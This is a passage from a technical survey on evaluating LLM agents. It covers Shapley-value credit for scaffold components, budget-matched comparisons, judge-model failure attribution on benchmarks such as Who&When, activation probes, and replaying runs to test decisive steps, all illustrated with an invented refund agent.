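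The reversals are also unreliable. The larger one depends on a score of 0.254 for the four-component combination, which averaged only 0.170 over ten repetitions. Liu's strongest interaction, in which structured reasoning and reflection each hurt alone but help together, also shrinks with repetition. The pair scored 0.126 more than their separate effects on tool use would predict in the single repetition, but only 0.045 more over ten. Much of the 63% that the additive effects leave unexplained may therefore be due to chance.

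In Liu's table of GSM8K results, a developer who added the best next component at each step would have found the best combination. Tool use alone scores 0.22, adding reflection raises the score to 0.33, and adding structured reasoning to those two raises it to 0.43. These scores contradict Liu's claim that adding components one at a time would stop at tool use, which Liu gives as a reason to call the method unreliable.

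A component's measured contribution also depends on how the prompts are worded. When Liu rewrote the prompts in three ways, tool use alone beat the full agent each time, by 3% to 20%, but the ranking of the other combinations changed a lot. If a component gets a small negative value, a developer has reason to try rewriting its prompt before dropping the component.

### What counts as a part, and what replaces it

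In game theory, players are the things that share the credit. Liu treats each paragraph of a prompt as a player and leaves out missing players without replacing them. Other studies also report Shapley values, but they choose different players or handle missing ones differently, so they measure different quantities.

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CapaBench, in which the players are four roles: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Llama-3-8B fills every role at first, and v(S) is the success rate when the model under test takes over the roles in S. Four roles give only 16 combinations, so the researchers tested them all. Replacing Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all four roles raised success on theorem proving from 5% to 85%, and the action role accounted for 66 of those 80 percentage points.

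That figure measures how much a better model in the action role improves the score, not how much the role itself contributes. For the support agent, this method could give the checker a value of zero because the small model checks refunds as well as a large one, even though removing the checker would lower the score by 28 points.

The choice of default model affects the results too. When Yang and colleagues replaced Llama with GPT-3.5 as the default, about 92% of pairs of tested models kept their order in the reasoning role, but only 58% did in the reflection role, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Building an agent from the highest-valued model for each role had mixed results. This agent beat the best single model on four groups of tasks, for example by 43.3% to 37.5% in online shopping. On mathematics it scored 83.8%, below the 86.6% that Qwen2.5-32B scored when it filled all four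 roles. Each value came from tests with Llama in the other roles, so it may not hold when several strong models work together.

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) treats individual tools as the players and runs the agent without the tools missing from S. v(S) measures how close in meaning the agent's answer is to the one it gives with every tool available. When Horovicz added four irrelevant tools to three useful ones, the expected tool ranked first on six of seven prompts. Its average value was 0.53, compared with 0.07 for the irrelevant tools.

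Because AgentSHAP measures similarity to the usual answer rather than correctness, a tool that reliably leads the agent to the same wrong answer would get a high value. For the support agent, "I have refunded $40" and "I have refunded $55" would probably count as nearly the same message, though only one refund is right. AgentSHAP can show what an answer depended on, but a developer who wants to know what contributed to the score should use the grader's result as v(S).

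Lu and colleagues measured each agent's importance in the same teams using several kinds of replacement. Removing agents concentrated the importance in a few of them, such as the orchestrator that hands out the work, because little functions without it. Swapping an agent's model for another spread the importance more widely. When they selected one agent for a better prompt, the average success rate was 44.2% if they chose by importance under removal and 48.0% if they chose by the measured effect of a better prompt.

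They also tested having a judge model predict how the team would have done without an agent, which takes less compute than removing the agent and rerunning the task. On PlanCraft, a benchmark of Minecraft crafting tasks, the judge's predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success where the real run failed. Stronger judges were not consistently better.

Deleting text from a prompt also shortens it, so the score may change because of the lost content or the shorter length. In *What Is a Skill Worth?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate these effects for skills, which are long instruction documents containing rules, examples and scripts. They measure each unit of a skill twice, once by deleting it and once by replacing it with neutral filler of the same length. The drop in score with filler measures what the content contributes. Subtracting the drop in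 score after deletion gives the harm done by the unit's length. If a rule has useful content but its length does a lot of harm, it is worth shortening rather than deleting. The method assumes that the filler does no harm beyond taking up space.

Li and colleagues also exclude combinations that would break the document, such as an instruction to run a script that is no longer there. Testing those would show how the agent copes with a faulty manual. Similarly, if the developer removes the support agent's search tool but leaves the instruction to use it, the agent may waste steps calling a tool that doesn't exist.

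### Cutting the cost

Testing every combination of parts quickly becomes impractical. Five parts have 32 combinations, ten have 1,024, and twenty have more than a million, and each combination needs runs on many tasks.

AgentSHAP always tests the removal of each single tool and then samples a fraction of the remaining combinations. With eight tools and a fraction of one half, this takes about 130 tests instead of 256. That reduction is modest, and the number of tests still doubles with each extra tool, so sixteen tools would need more than 32,000 at the same fraction.

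Sampling orders is cheaper for large scaffolds. The developer draws a random order, adds the parts one by one, and records each change in the score. One order of n parts needs n + 1 tests and gives one estimate for every part, and averaging over several orders brings the estimates closer to the Shapley values. Li and colleagues calculate that ten orders for a skill of 50 units would take 40,800 runs, with 40 tasks and both ways of removing a unit. They reduce this in two ways:

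- Each order uses only eight of the tasks, but the same eight throughout, so that differences in difficulty largely cancel out.
- An order stops once its score is close to the full skill's, and the units not yet added get zero for that order.

By their formula, this leaves about 1,900 runs. Stopping early can give too little credit to a unit that comes late, so the tolerance has to be small compared with the effects that matter.

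A developer may not need to calculate Shapley values in full. Lu and colleagues found that single removals ranked agents similarly, with average rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.82, and used about a twelfth to a half of the tokens. On the office tasks with duplicate roles, the correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. A developer can reasonably start with single removals, then test combinations of parts that depend on each other or could do each other's work.

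### Parts that are useless without each other

The checker's Shapley value is 14, although it doesn't raise the score on its own and removing it lowers the score by 28. Critics argue that such averages mislead. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example f = X₁ + 2X₂X₃, where the three inputs are independent, each averages zero, and each equals 1 in the case to be explained. All three get a Shapley value of 1, even though changing X₂ or X₃ alone has twice the effect of changing X₁.

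*Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) defends the equal split by arguing that, intuitively, two features that achieve nothing separately and a great deal together should share the credit equally. That is a fair argument about how to divide credit, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to keep the checker. Going by the equal split, the developer would expect removing the checker to lower the score by 14 points, when it would actually lower it by 28.

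Reporting the joint effect separately solves this problem. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) shows that the Shapley value splits each joint effect evenly among the parts involved. For the support agent, search contributes 24 points alone, the checker contributes 0, and the two together add another 28. Their Shapley values are therefore 24 + 14 = 38 for search and 0 + 14 = 14 for the checker. Readers can work out how much the score falls without either part from the three original figures, but not from the two Shapley values alone.

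A harder problem is that each part's share of the credit depends on how the developer divides the scaffold. In an example from *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026), two indispensable contributors each get half the credit. If one registers as two indispensable pieces, each piece gets a third, so that contributor's share rises to two thirds.

The same thing happens if the developer lists the support agent's search tool as two parts, one that writes the query and one that fetches the passage. Neither works without the other, so they share the 24 points that search adds alone, and the 28 joint points are now split three ways. Search's total rises from 38 to about 42.7 and the checker's falls from 14 to about 9.3, although the agent hasn't changed. Kumar and colleagues show a similar effect for duplicate features. A developer should therefore settle the list of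 parts before seeing any scores, and group pieces that nobody would use separately into one part.

### Equal budgets

A part may raise the score only because it gives the agent more attempts. Suppose the checker usually sends the support agent back for a second try after a mistake. Two independent tries, each with a 44% chance of success, would succeed at least once 69% of the time, which is close to the 72% the agent achieves with its checker. The developer should therefore give the agent without a checker the same number of steps and model calls, and a plain instruction to review its work. If it then passes 68 tasks, the checker's comparison with the policy accounts for only 4 points of the 28-point gain.

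*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) compares three add-ons that let a web agent save workflows, code or lessons from earlier tasks with a plain agent given 15 steps per task instead of 10. With Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent succeeded on 44.8% of WebArena tasks and used about 74,000 tokens per task. The agents with add-ons succeeded on 39.3% to 41.0% and used 83,000 to 107,000 tokens per task.

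The plain agent also came first with two other models, although with GPT-5.4-mini it used more tokens than two of the three add-ons. Hajimiri and colleagues acknowledge that the match was only approximate. Their plain agent also had a filter that removed duplicated text from web pages, so the extra steps may not account for all of its lead.

Even with matched token budgets, a small experiment may not show whether a multi-agent design gains from dividing the work or from using more tokens. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) reports a pilot on 40 tax cases in which a multi-agent design had an accuracy of 0.830 and a single agent with a matched token budget had 0.765. The extra tokens had improved the single agent by only about one percentage point, which suggests that dividing the work helped. But the sample was too small to rule out the budget as the explanation,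 and the result was inconclusive under the criterion set in advance.

Equal budgets can also create a false result, as Nguyen, Tan and colleagues found in *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026). They divided a household agent's prompt into four slots, for its role, strategy, format rules and control advice (such as not repeating an action that had no effect). An automatic optimiser wrote the text and tested it in practice runs. Optimising only the control slot, with 32 practice runs, raised success on 134 new tasks from 0.642 to 0.761. Optimising all four slots, with 64 runs shared between them, raised it only to 0.657.

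All four slots stayed empty, so the apparent severe interference between them was not real. Sixteen runs per slot were too few for the optimiser to accept any change, which left the "full" agent with exactly the same prompt as the original. Its gain of 0.015, or two tasks, was chance. When Nguyen and colleagues spent all 64 runs on the control slot, success rose to 0.724. Before comparing combinations, a developer should check that each one contains the parts it is supposed to.

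Experiments also need to control for text length. Liu tried to rule it out as an explanation by comparing real components with meaningless padding, but the padded agents scored about 0.03, roughly the same as agents without tools. The padded agents probably had no tools either. If so, the comparison can't show whether extra text harms an agent that has them.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) uses a better control. On retail tasks from τ²-bench, some agents received a handwritten plan for the task, and others received the same number of words from the shop's policy in random order. The real plans raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4) across 265 matched pairs of runs. Agents given the shuffled words did about as well as agents given no added text.

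Higher spending probably doesn't explain the gain. In a related experiment by the same researchers, runs cost an average of 1.35 cents with a real plan and 1.44 cents with shuffled words. A more serious doubt is that the plans' author may have seen the expected actions and written the solution into the plan, since nobody recorded what the author knew.

The same study included a verifier that reads the end of the conversation and accepts or rejects the finished work. It runs after the grader has determined the result, so it cannot change the success rate. The measured rate was still 40.2% with the verifier and 37.9% without it, so a difference of 2.3 percentage points can arise even when a part has no effect on success. The verifier rejected 83 of 137 failed runs and 16 of 92 successful ones, at a cost of less than a cent per run.

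To compare such different parts, Zhang, Xu and Chen calculate the net value of adding one as

V × ΔP + L × ΔF − ΔC

where V is the value of a success, L is the loss from accepting a failure, ΔP is the rise in the success rate, ΔF is the fall in the rate of accepted failures, and ΔC is the added cost. On tasks that change an order or an account, they estimate that the plans are worth $1.97 per run and the verifier $1.53 if an accepted failure costs $2. If it costs $200, the plans are worth $35 and the verifier $97. A support agent would already have sent the refund by the time this verifier rejected its work, so for the shop, L × ΔF should include only the losses that its staff could still prevent.

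## Finding the decisive step by reading the transcript

Removing parts of a scaffold shows what each part adds on average, but not where a particular run went wrong. If the invented support agent refunds $46 when it should refund $40, the developer wants to know which step caused the error. Researchers call this problem failure attribution and call the step responsible the decisive step. The easiest way to look for it is to give a judge model the transcript and ask which step it was.

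### Three definitions and one failed refund

Suppose the support agent has its policy search and its checker, and the scaffold automatically sends any refund that the checker approves. One run on the kettle ticket goes like this:

1. The agent reads the ticket.
2. It finds the policy, which excludes the delivery charge.
3. It looks up the order and finds $40 for the kettle and $6 for delivery.
4. It plans a refund of $46.
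5. The checker compares the plan with the policy and wrongly approves it.
6. The refund tool sends $46.
7. The agent tells the customer.

Who&When, the benchmark that opened this line of research in May 2025, asks for the earliest error that caused the failure. Here that is step 4. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *RAFFLES*, turn this idea into a formula. If Ω is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, the decisive step is

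t* = min { t : step t is an error, and Ω = 1 for some run with a different action at t }

The formula needs the condition that the step is an error. A different action at step 3, such as fetching only the item price, might also have led to a $40 refund, even though step 3 was not an error.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use another definition for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They look for the earliest point after which every continuation fails:

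t* = min { t : Ω(T≤t ⊕ T′) = 0 for every feasible continuation T′ }

T≤t is the run up to and including step t, and ⊕ joins it to a continuation. After step 4, the checker could still have rejected the plan. Failure became inevitable only when the checker approved the plan at step 5, so that is the decisive step. Chen and colleagues intend this result. If a later component is supposed to catch an error, they blame the missed check.

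*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looks for all the steps that contain an error that contributes to the failure and that nothing later corrects. In the kettle run, these are steps 4, 5 and 6, since the call that sends $46 is itself a wrong tool call.

Yeh and colleagues don't require that correcting a step would make the run succeed, both because annotators who only read transcripts can't check this and because errors can combine. Suppose the agent had also opened the wrong order at step 3, and that correcting one mistake wouldn't stop it from making the other. Correcting only the order would leave the delivery charge in the refund, and removing only the delivery charge would leave the refund on the wrong order. Neither error would be decisive under the formula in *RAFFLES*, although both contributed to the failure.

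### Judges on Who&When

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles work on one task. The tasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench. A program assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which average about nine steps. The other 58 runs come from a hand-designed team and are several times longer. People labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

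The benchmark paper tests three ways of asking a judge model to find the decisive error. In the first, the judge sees the whole transcript at once. In the second, it sees one step at a time until it declares a step decisive. In the third, it chooses the half of the transcript that contains the error, and repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% for identifying the step. In a nine-step run, a random guess at the step is right 11% of the time.

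The agent is easier to identify partly because there are fewer agents than steps. A judge also gets credit for naming the right agent even if it picks the wrong one of that agent's steps. *VERSE* (2026), which presents a method for improving scaffolds, similarly found that reading a transcript identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the failing step.

In *RAFFLES*, the judge proposes a step and gives separate arguments that the step is an error, that it is the earliest one that mattered, and that correcting it would have changed the outcome. Three evaluators, also language models, each score one of these arguments from 0 to 100, and a simple program scores whether the proposed step matches the log. If the four scores add up to more than 350, the search ends. Otherwise the judge tries again using the criticism, up to a fixed number of rounds.

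With Claude Sonnet 4, this raised step accuracy from 29.4% with a single prompt to 51.6% on the short runs, and from 3.4% to 27.6% on the long runs (from 2 to 16 of 58). In about a fifth of the short runs, the judge kept an incorrect answer through both rounds of revision, which Zhu, Hong and colleagues attribute to overconfident evaluators. They also argue that structured reasoning can replace compute-intensive reruns of the task, particularly for short runs. On the long runs, however, a method that reruns the task many times and compares the results had scored 41.4%, well above *RAFFLES*, though with a different model.

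Newer models do fairly well without such a procedure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them by asking directly. GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest step accuracy on short runs (52.4%), and Opus 4.8 had the highest on long runs (39.3%). These percentages are consistent with samples of 63 short and 28 long runs, about half of each part of Who&When, so we can't tell from them whether the newer models beat *RAFFLES*. On the long runs, Opus 4.8 got only one more right than the next-best models.

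### What the judge needs to see

The transcripts in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Suppose the developer's record of the failed refund shows only that the checker approved $46. The checker may have misread the policy, or the scaffold may never have passed the policy to it. In the second case, rewriting the checker's instructions wouldn't fix the problem. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed from outputs alone.

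TraceElephant therefore records the full input to every step, along with each agent's configuration and the system's design. It contains 220 failed runs from two multi-agent systems and one single-agent coding scaffold. The default judge was GPT-4o, which could look up the inputs and outputs of individual steps. The table shows how the judge's accuracy fell on the same runs when the researchers withheld parts of the record.

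| Record given to the judge | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without configuration and system design | 57% | 23% |
| Without the inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues describe the difference between 17% and 30% as a 76% improvement, which is a relative gain. The absolute gain is 13 percentage points. Letting the judge test its candidates by rerunning part of the task added another 3 points. A full record therefore helps more than a rerun here, and it takes less effort because a developer only has to save what the scaffold already sends to the model.

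Even with the full record, the judge had trouble finding early errors in one of the systems, Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team of specialists. It found 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of the run and 52% of those in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may not show until a later step fails, whereas a late error often leaves a visible contradiction nearby.

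### When naming the last step beats reading the run

A judge's accuracy can be hard to interpret if the labelled step tends to fall in the same place. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compared attribution methods with rules that always pick the first, middle or last step. On three sets of τ-bench failures, always picking the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

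The way they made the labels explains this. They searched each failed run for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. In the kettle run, that is step 6, when the money leaves. But many runs have no such step because the agent fails by stopping too soon. They labeled those runs at the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. In a larger set of 596 failures, only 66, or 11%, had a decisive step that replay could confirm. On failures with a confirmed step, the accuracy of the position rules fell to near chance.

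| Failed runs | Best position rule | Its accuracy | Tested method that reads the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, Llama 8B | Last | 96% | 12% |
| τ-bench airline, Llama 8B | Last | 88% | 53% |
| τ-bench airline, Llama 70B | Last | 67% | 31% |
| τ-bench airline, Gemma 27B | Last | 41% | 44% |
| τ-bench airline, Qwen 7B | Last | 15% | 32% |
| Who&When, short runs | First | 16% | 30% |
| Who&When, long runs | Last | 12% | 17% |
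| SWE-bench Verified | Middle | 5% | 3% |

The figures of 67% to 96% therefore apply to sets in which most agents gave up. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites them as a finding about existing benchmarks in general. That is too broad, because the same kind of rule gets only 12% to 16% on Who&When. But the paper's own experiment does show that the shortcut is of little use for repairs. When a strong model had to correct the last step instead of a step of its choice, the benefit of its corrections fell by 17.1 percentage points.

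Much of one judge's apparent error on the τ-bench sets was a disagreement about what "decisive" means, not poor reading. The judge, Mistral-Small-24B, scored 41% on the Llama 8B airline runs and 5% on the Llama 70B ones. When Naagarajan and Streif told it to name the point where the agent gave up if the agent had simply stopped, its scores rose to 85% and 31%. Anyone who uses a judge for this task should state the definition in the prompt.

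They recommend reporting the gain over position,

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position rule

and choosing the position rule on one half of the runs and scoring it on the other, so that the comparison doesn't favour the rule. By simple subtraction, *RAFFLES* gains about 36 points on the short Who&When runs and 16 on the long ones. The original Who&When judges' best result on the long runs, which Naagarajan and Streif give as 8.8%, was below the 12% for always naming the last step. The correction therefore preserves some of the reported progress.

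### Signals that the judge's answer leaves out

A judge model's activations may indicate which step went wrong even when its answer doesn't. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested this on seven open models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They had each model read the Who&When transcripts and recorded its activations at the end of every step. On the training runs, they fitted a linear probe, a classifier that scores each step by a weighted sum of its activations, to separate the labelled step from the others. On new runs, they chose the step with the highest score.

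For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe found the labelled step in 47.6% of short runs, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14.3%. On long runs, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%. The researchers call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

Grafting is an attempt to close the gap by altering the model as it answers. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between positions in the text. Some heads attended mostly to the labelled step in the training runs, and others contributed strongly to the step number in the model's answer. Grafting takes a vote among the first group and pushes the second group towards the winning step. It raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on short runs from 14.3% to 30.2%, which is evidence that the model had usable information its normal answer did not reflect.

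The comparison between probes and prompts is less clear, because the probe learned from labelled runs while the prompted model had no labelled examples. The probe could have picked up patterns specific to the benchmark, such as which agents annotators usually blame or where in a run the labels fall. Always naming the first step gets only 16% on the short runs, so that rule can't account for the probe's 47.6%, but a probe can combine several such cues. Zheng, Wu and colleagues report no control that uses only a step's position and the agent's role. The gap between probes and prompts may also be smaller in larger models. On what appear to be the same test runs, GPT-5.6 Terra's direct answers were more accurate than any of the small models' probes.

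Another approach learns from successful runs, which are plentiful and need no labels for individual steps. Yeh and colleagues represent each step by a model's activations and train a small network on 100 successful runs to reproduce how those activations change from step to step. In a failed run, the network predicts what step t would look like if the run were going normally. The step's anomaly score is the squared distance between the actual activations h and the predicted ones ĥ:

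e = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The method flags steps above a threshold as errors, and sets the threshold using successful runs that the network hasn't seen. Yeh and colleagues report that its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, beats those of prompted models, including GPT-5, by 20% on tasks like those in training and by 7% on unfamiliar ones. It also runs 200 to 5,000 times faster. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also learns normal patterns from successful runs, but then has a language model judge the suspicious steps.

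An unusual step isn't always an error, though, and errors can be common. If many of the support agent's passing runs skip the policy search, a network trained on them will treat skipping it as normal. Naagarajan and Streif also measured how far each step's activations lay from those in successful runs. This distance predicted fairly well whether a run had failed (AUC 0.79). But the most unusual step matched the label in only 12% of the retail failures, partly because many of those labels mark the point of giving up.

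### Why experts disagree

People disagree about the decisive step even when they understand the run. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked every step that helped cause the failure in 289 runs. They differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of the correct route. In one example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code, so they blame different steps.

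Agreement was higher in TraceElephant, where annotators had a formal definition and full records. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until everybody agreed. Each run therefore has one label, but the labels don't show which cases were uncertain.

It seems easier to agree on whether a step is wrong than on whether it caused the failure. *CatchBench* (2026) cites a set of 8,509 steps that annotators labelled correct, neutral or incorrect with 89.1% agreement. This figure isn't directly comparable with alpha because it doesn't correct for chance agreement. Many failed runs also contain several errors to choose from. In TRAIL, another collection of annotated runs, Naagarajan and Streif counted more than one labelled error in 81% of runs, with an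 average of about four.

In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks underrated models by marking reasonable answers wrong. When they sampled several answers from each model, the answers covered many of the steps that different experts had chosen. Their criticism of using a single label is fair, but a model that names more steps also has more chances to match an expert's choice. It would be useful to compare the models with a rule that picks the same number of steps by their position in the transcript.

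Inserting an error on purpose removes the need to judge where a run went wrong. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and inserts an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only runs whose outcome changes from success to failure, which leaves 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. The labels work for locating the first harmful error, but under TraceElephant's definition the decisive step could still be a later check that should have caught it. Inserted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents make on their own. Annotation rules differ between benchmarks, as *LongRCA Bench* (2026) finds, so a judge's score on one is a poor guide to its score on another.

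### What a wrong attribution costs

Near misses are often harmless. If a judge picks step 3 of the kettle run, a developer who looks there will probably read on and notice the $46 plan in step 4. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, *RAFFLES* named the exact step in 44% of the short Who&When runs and came within two steps in 74%. The 74% is less impressive because two steps on either side can cover five steps of a nine-step run. A single prompt to the same model came within two steps in 64%.

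A plausible explanation that blames the wrong component can make a developer stop looking for the real fault. Suppose the judge blames step 2 because the agent's search query was too vague, so the developer rewrites the search instructions and runs the ticket again. If the real fault is a delivery mistake that the agent makes in only three of ten attempts, the new run has a 70% chance of passing, and the repair will seem to have worked. The search prompt will be longer, but the fault will remain. Running the ticket ten more times would probably expose the mistake, since all ten runs would pass only about 3% of the time.

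Good attributions can help with repairs. *AgenTracer* (2026) trained a model to trace failures and gave its feedback to existing multi-agent systems, whose performance improved by 4.8% to 14.2%. Any prompt to reconsider might help, so crediting this gain to finding the right step would require comparing it with the gain from equally detailed feedback about a wrong step.

Canale and Soulis note that an effective repair can come at a different point from the original cause. In the kettle run, the developer could rewrite the planning instructions so that the agent excludes the delivery charge, or fix the checker so that it rejects any refund that breaks the policy. Fixing the checker might be the better repair, even though the planning error at step 4 came first, because it could also catch other planning mistakes. Before trying either change on all 100 tickets, the developer can restore the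 failed run to just before the suspected step, correct only that step, and see whether the agent now refunds $40.

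## Testing a step by replaying the run

Suppose a judge model blames the agent's plan for the $46 refund in the invented kettle run. The developer can test this by replaying the run from just before the plan, with that one step changed or resampled. The plan mattered if a $40 refund is more common in these replays than in replays that keep the original plan.

### From a recorded run to a success rate

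*Causal Agent Replay*, which comes with an open-source tool, writes a run as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

The state sₜ is everything the model has in front of it at step t: the system prompt, the tool descriptions and all the messages so far. The model draws its action aₜ from π(· | sₜ), a probability distribution over actions, so it may act differently when it meets the same state again. The tool returns the result oₜ, and y scores the outcome from 0 to 1. To test step t, a developer does the following:

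1. Restore the exact state before step t, including any database or file the agent can reach.
2. Redraw the action or replace it.
3. Let the same agent, with the same model and settings, continue to the end, and repeat this k times.
4. Compare the success rate with the rate when the original action stays in place, and calculate an interval for the difference.

The paper defines five interventions for the second operation.

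| Intervention | What changes at step t | In the invented kettle run |
|---|---|---|
| do_resample | The model draws the action again from the same state | The agent plans the refund afresh |
| do_action | The developer forces a particular action | The plan says $40 |
| do_observation | The developer replaces the tool's result | The order lookup returns only the kettle's price |
| do_context | The developer edits the earlier messages | A new line says that delivery is not refundable |
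| do_policy | Another model takes over from step t onwards | A stronger model plans the refund and finishes the run |

Redrawing is the basic test because it keeps the model, its instructions and the state the same, so the result shows how much the outcome depended on that draw and the ones after it. The other interventions suit narrower questions. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of search agents, changes an observation by deleting one of the ten documents that a search returned and replaying the run from there. Repeating this for every document at every search step measures each document's effect separately.

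### Redrawing one step redraws the rest

After a restart, the agent makes all its later decisions again, so testing an early step also tests every step after it. Suppose a failed run has three steps. In step 1, the agent greets the customer, which doesn't affect the refund. In step 2, it decides the refund amount, which it gets right 55% of the time. In step 3, it sends that amount.

| Step redrawn | What the agent does again | Success rate |
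|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greeting, decision, payment | 55% |
| 2 | Decision, payment | 55% |
| 3 | Payment | 0% |

When replays of each step are compared with the original failure, the greeting looks exactly as important as the decision. More continuations won't separate them, because both true rates are 55%. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, proves that on every run of a similar four-step chain, a step with no path to the outcome has the same measured effect as the decisive one.

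*Causal Agent Replay* deals with this by blaming the latest step where redrawing still changes the outcome and the interval for that change excludes zero. In the example, redrawing step 2 can still rescue the run and redrawing step 3 can't, so the rule picks step 2. The paper calls this step the point of commitment, which is close to TraceElephant's definition of the decisive step. In the kettle run, the rule would also pick the checker's approval, if the checker sometimes rejects such a plan. A developer who wants to find the earliest error has to force a correct action at each suspected step instead.

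The developer can apply the rule without testing every step. If no continuation can succeed from one point in a run, none can succeed from any later point, so the developer can test the middle step first and then keep halving the remaining steps. A run of 66 steps needs about seven tests this way, but a single test that gives the wrong result by chance sends the search into the wrong half.

The developer can also measure how much the success rate drops from one step to the next. Keeping the greeting and redrawing everything after it is the same as redrawing from step 2, so the greeting lowers the rate by 55 − 55 = 0 points and the decision lowers it by 55 − 0 = 55. These drops add up to the total fall from the agent's usual success rate to failure.

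### When the rule picks the wrong step

The rule picks the latest step with a detectable effect, so its answer can depend on how many continuations the developer runs. Suppose redrawing the kettle plan gives $40 in 70% of cases, and the checker rejects a $46 plan only 10% of the time, after which the agent corrects it. With five continuations from the checker's step, there is a 59% chance that all of them fail and the rule picks the plan. With 100, about ten succeed and the rule picks the checker. The drops in success rate between steps are more informative here. The rate is 73% from the plan, 10% from the checker and 0% from the payment, so the plan accounts for 63 percentage points and the checker for 10.

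Redrawing also can't measure a step's effect if the model always makes the same choice. If the agent plans $46 every time from this state, the measured effect of that step is zero, however much the plan matters. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the redrawn action differed from the original. *Thought Anchors* (2025) redraws single sentences in a model's reasoning and counts only the redraws that differ from the original. For actions that never change, He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, substitute a different action, execute it and give the agent the tool's actual result. This instead measures the effect of an action that the agent would rarely or never have chosen.

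The agent may also return to the idea the developer removed, which complicates the test. The invented agent might leave the delivery charge out of its plan and then add it back when it fills in the refund form. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem in reasoning text. It counts how many redraws it takes to eliminate a sentence's content, and measures the effect on the answer only when that content is fully absent. Without such a check, a developer could wrongly conclude that a step didn't cause a mistake, just because the agent repeated the mistake later.

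Instead of using the last-rescuing-step rule, Mahale proposes reusing the original run's random numbers for all the later steps. If the agent redraws its greeting and the rest of the run repeats unchanged, the greeting's effect is exactly zero. In Mahale's four-step chain, one step retrieves a value, a later step copies it correctly 90% of the time, and the other steps do nothing. The outcome is the average of the retrieved and copied values. Over 60 simulated runs, the last-rescuing-step rule picked the copying step every time, while the method using shared random numbers picked the retrieval step in 52. Mahale considers both answers correct, because the rule finds where the outcome became fixed and the other method finds whose action made the difference.

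Using shared random numbers can also miss a step's effect. In the one run in ten where the copying step reverses the value, the two contributions cancel, and the measured effect of the retrieval is also exactly zero. The method is also hard to apply to a language model, because once two versions of a run contain different text, the same random numbers no longer select the same words. Mahale calculated how much this affects the method on artificial distributions but did not test it on a model.

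### Errors that cause a failure only together

The agent overpays the kettle customer only if it makes a wrong plan and the checker approves it. Suppose that on a fresh draw the agent plans to refund $46 in 30% of cases, the checker approves a wrong plan in 30% of cases, and a rejected plan always leads to the correct refund.

| Steps kept as recorded | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Wrong plan and approval | 100% |
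| Wrong plan only | 30% |
| Approval only | 30% |
| Neither | 9% |

Replaying the run from the plan redraws both the plan and the checker, and lowers the failure rate by 91 points. Replaying from the checker lowers it by 70. These drops add up to 161 points, far more than the 91 from redrawing both steps. Redrawing each step while keeping the other as recorded gives 70 + 70 = 140, which is still too high, and measuring each one while the other also varies gives 21 + 21 = 42, which is too low. The last-rescuing-step rule selects the checker and leaves out the plan. The drops between successive steps do sum to 91, but they assign 21 points to the plan and 70 to the checker only because the checker comes later.

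When applied to steps instead of scaffold components, the Shapley value averages each step's effect over both orders, which gives each step (70 + 21)/2 = 45.5 points. *Causal Agent Replay* tests this on a simulated failure of the same kind, with a true total of 0.91. Its estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two responsible steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant step.

Calculating a step's Shapley value requires runs in which an early step changes and a later one stays as recorded, and some of these runs make little sense. For example, a recorded approval of $46 is meaningless if the agent now plans $40. In Mahale's chain, when the retrieved value changed, the system would have taken the recorded copying action only about 10% of the time. Part of a step's Shapley value can therefore come from runs that the agent would rarely produce.

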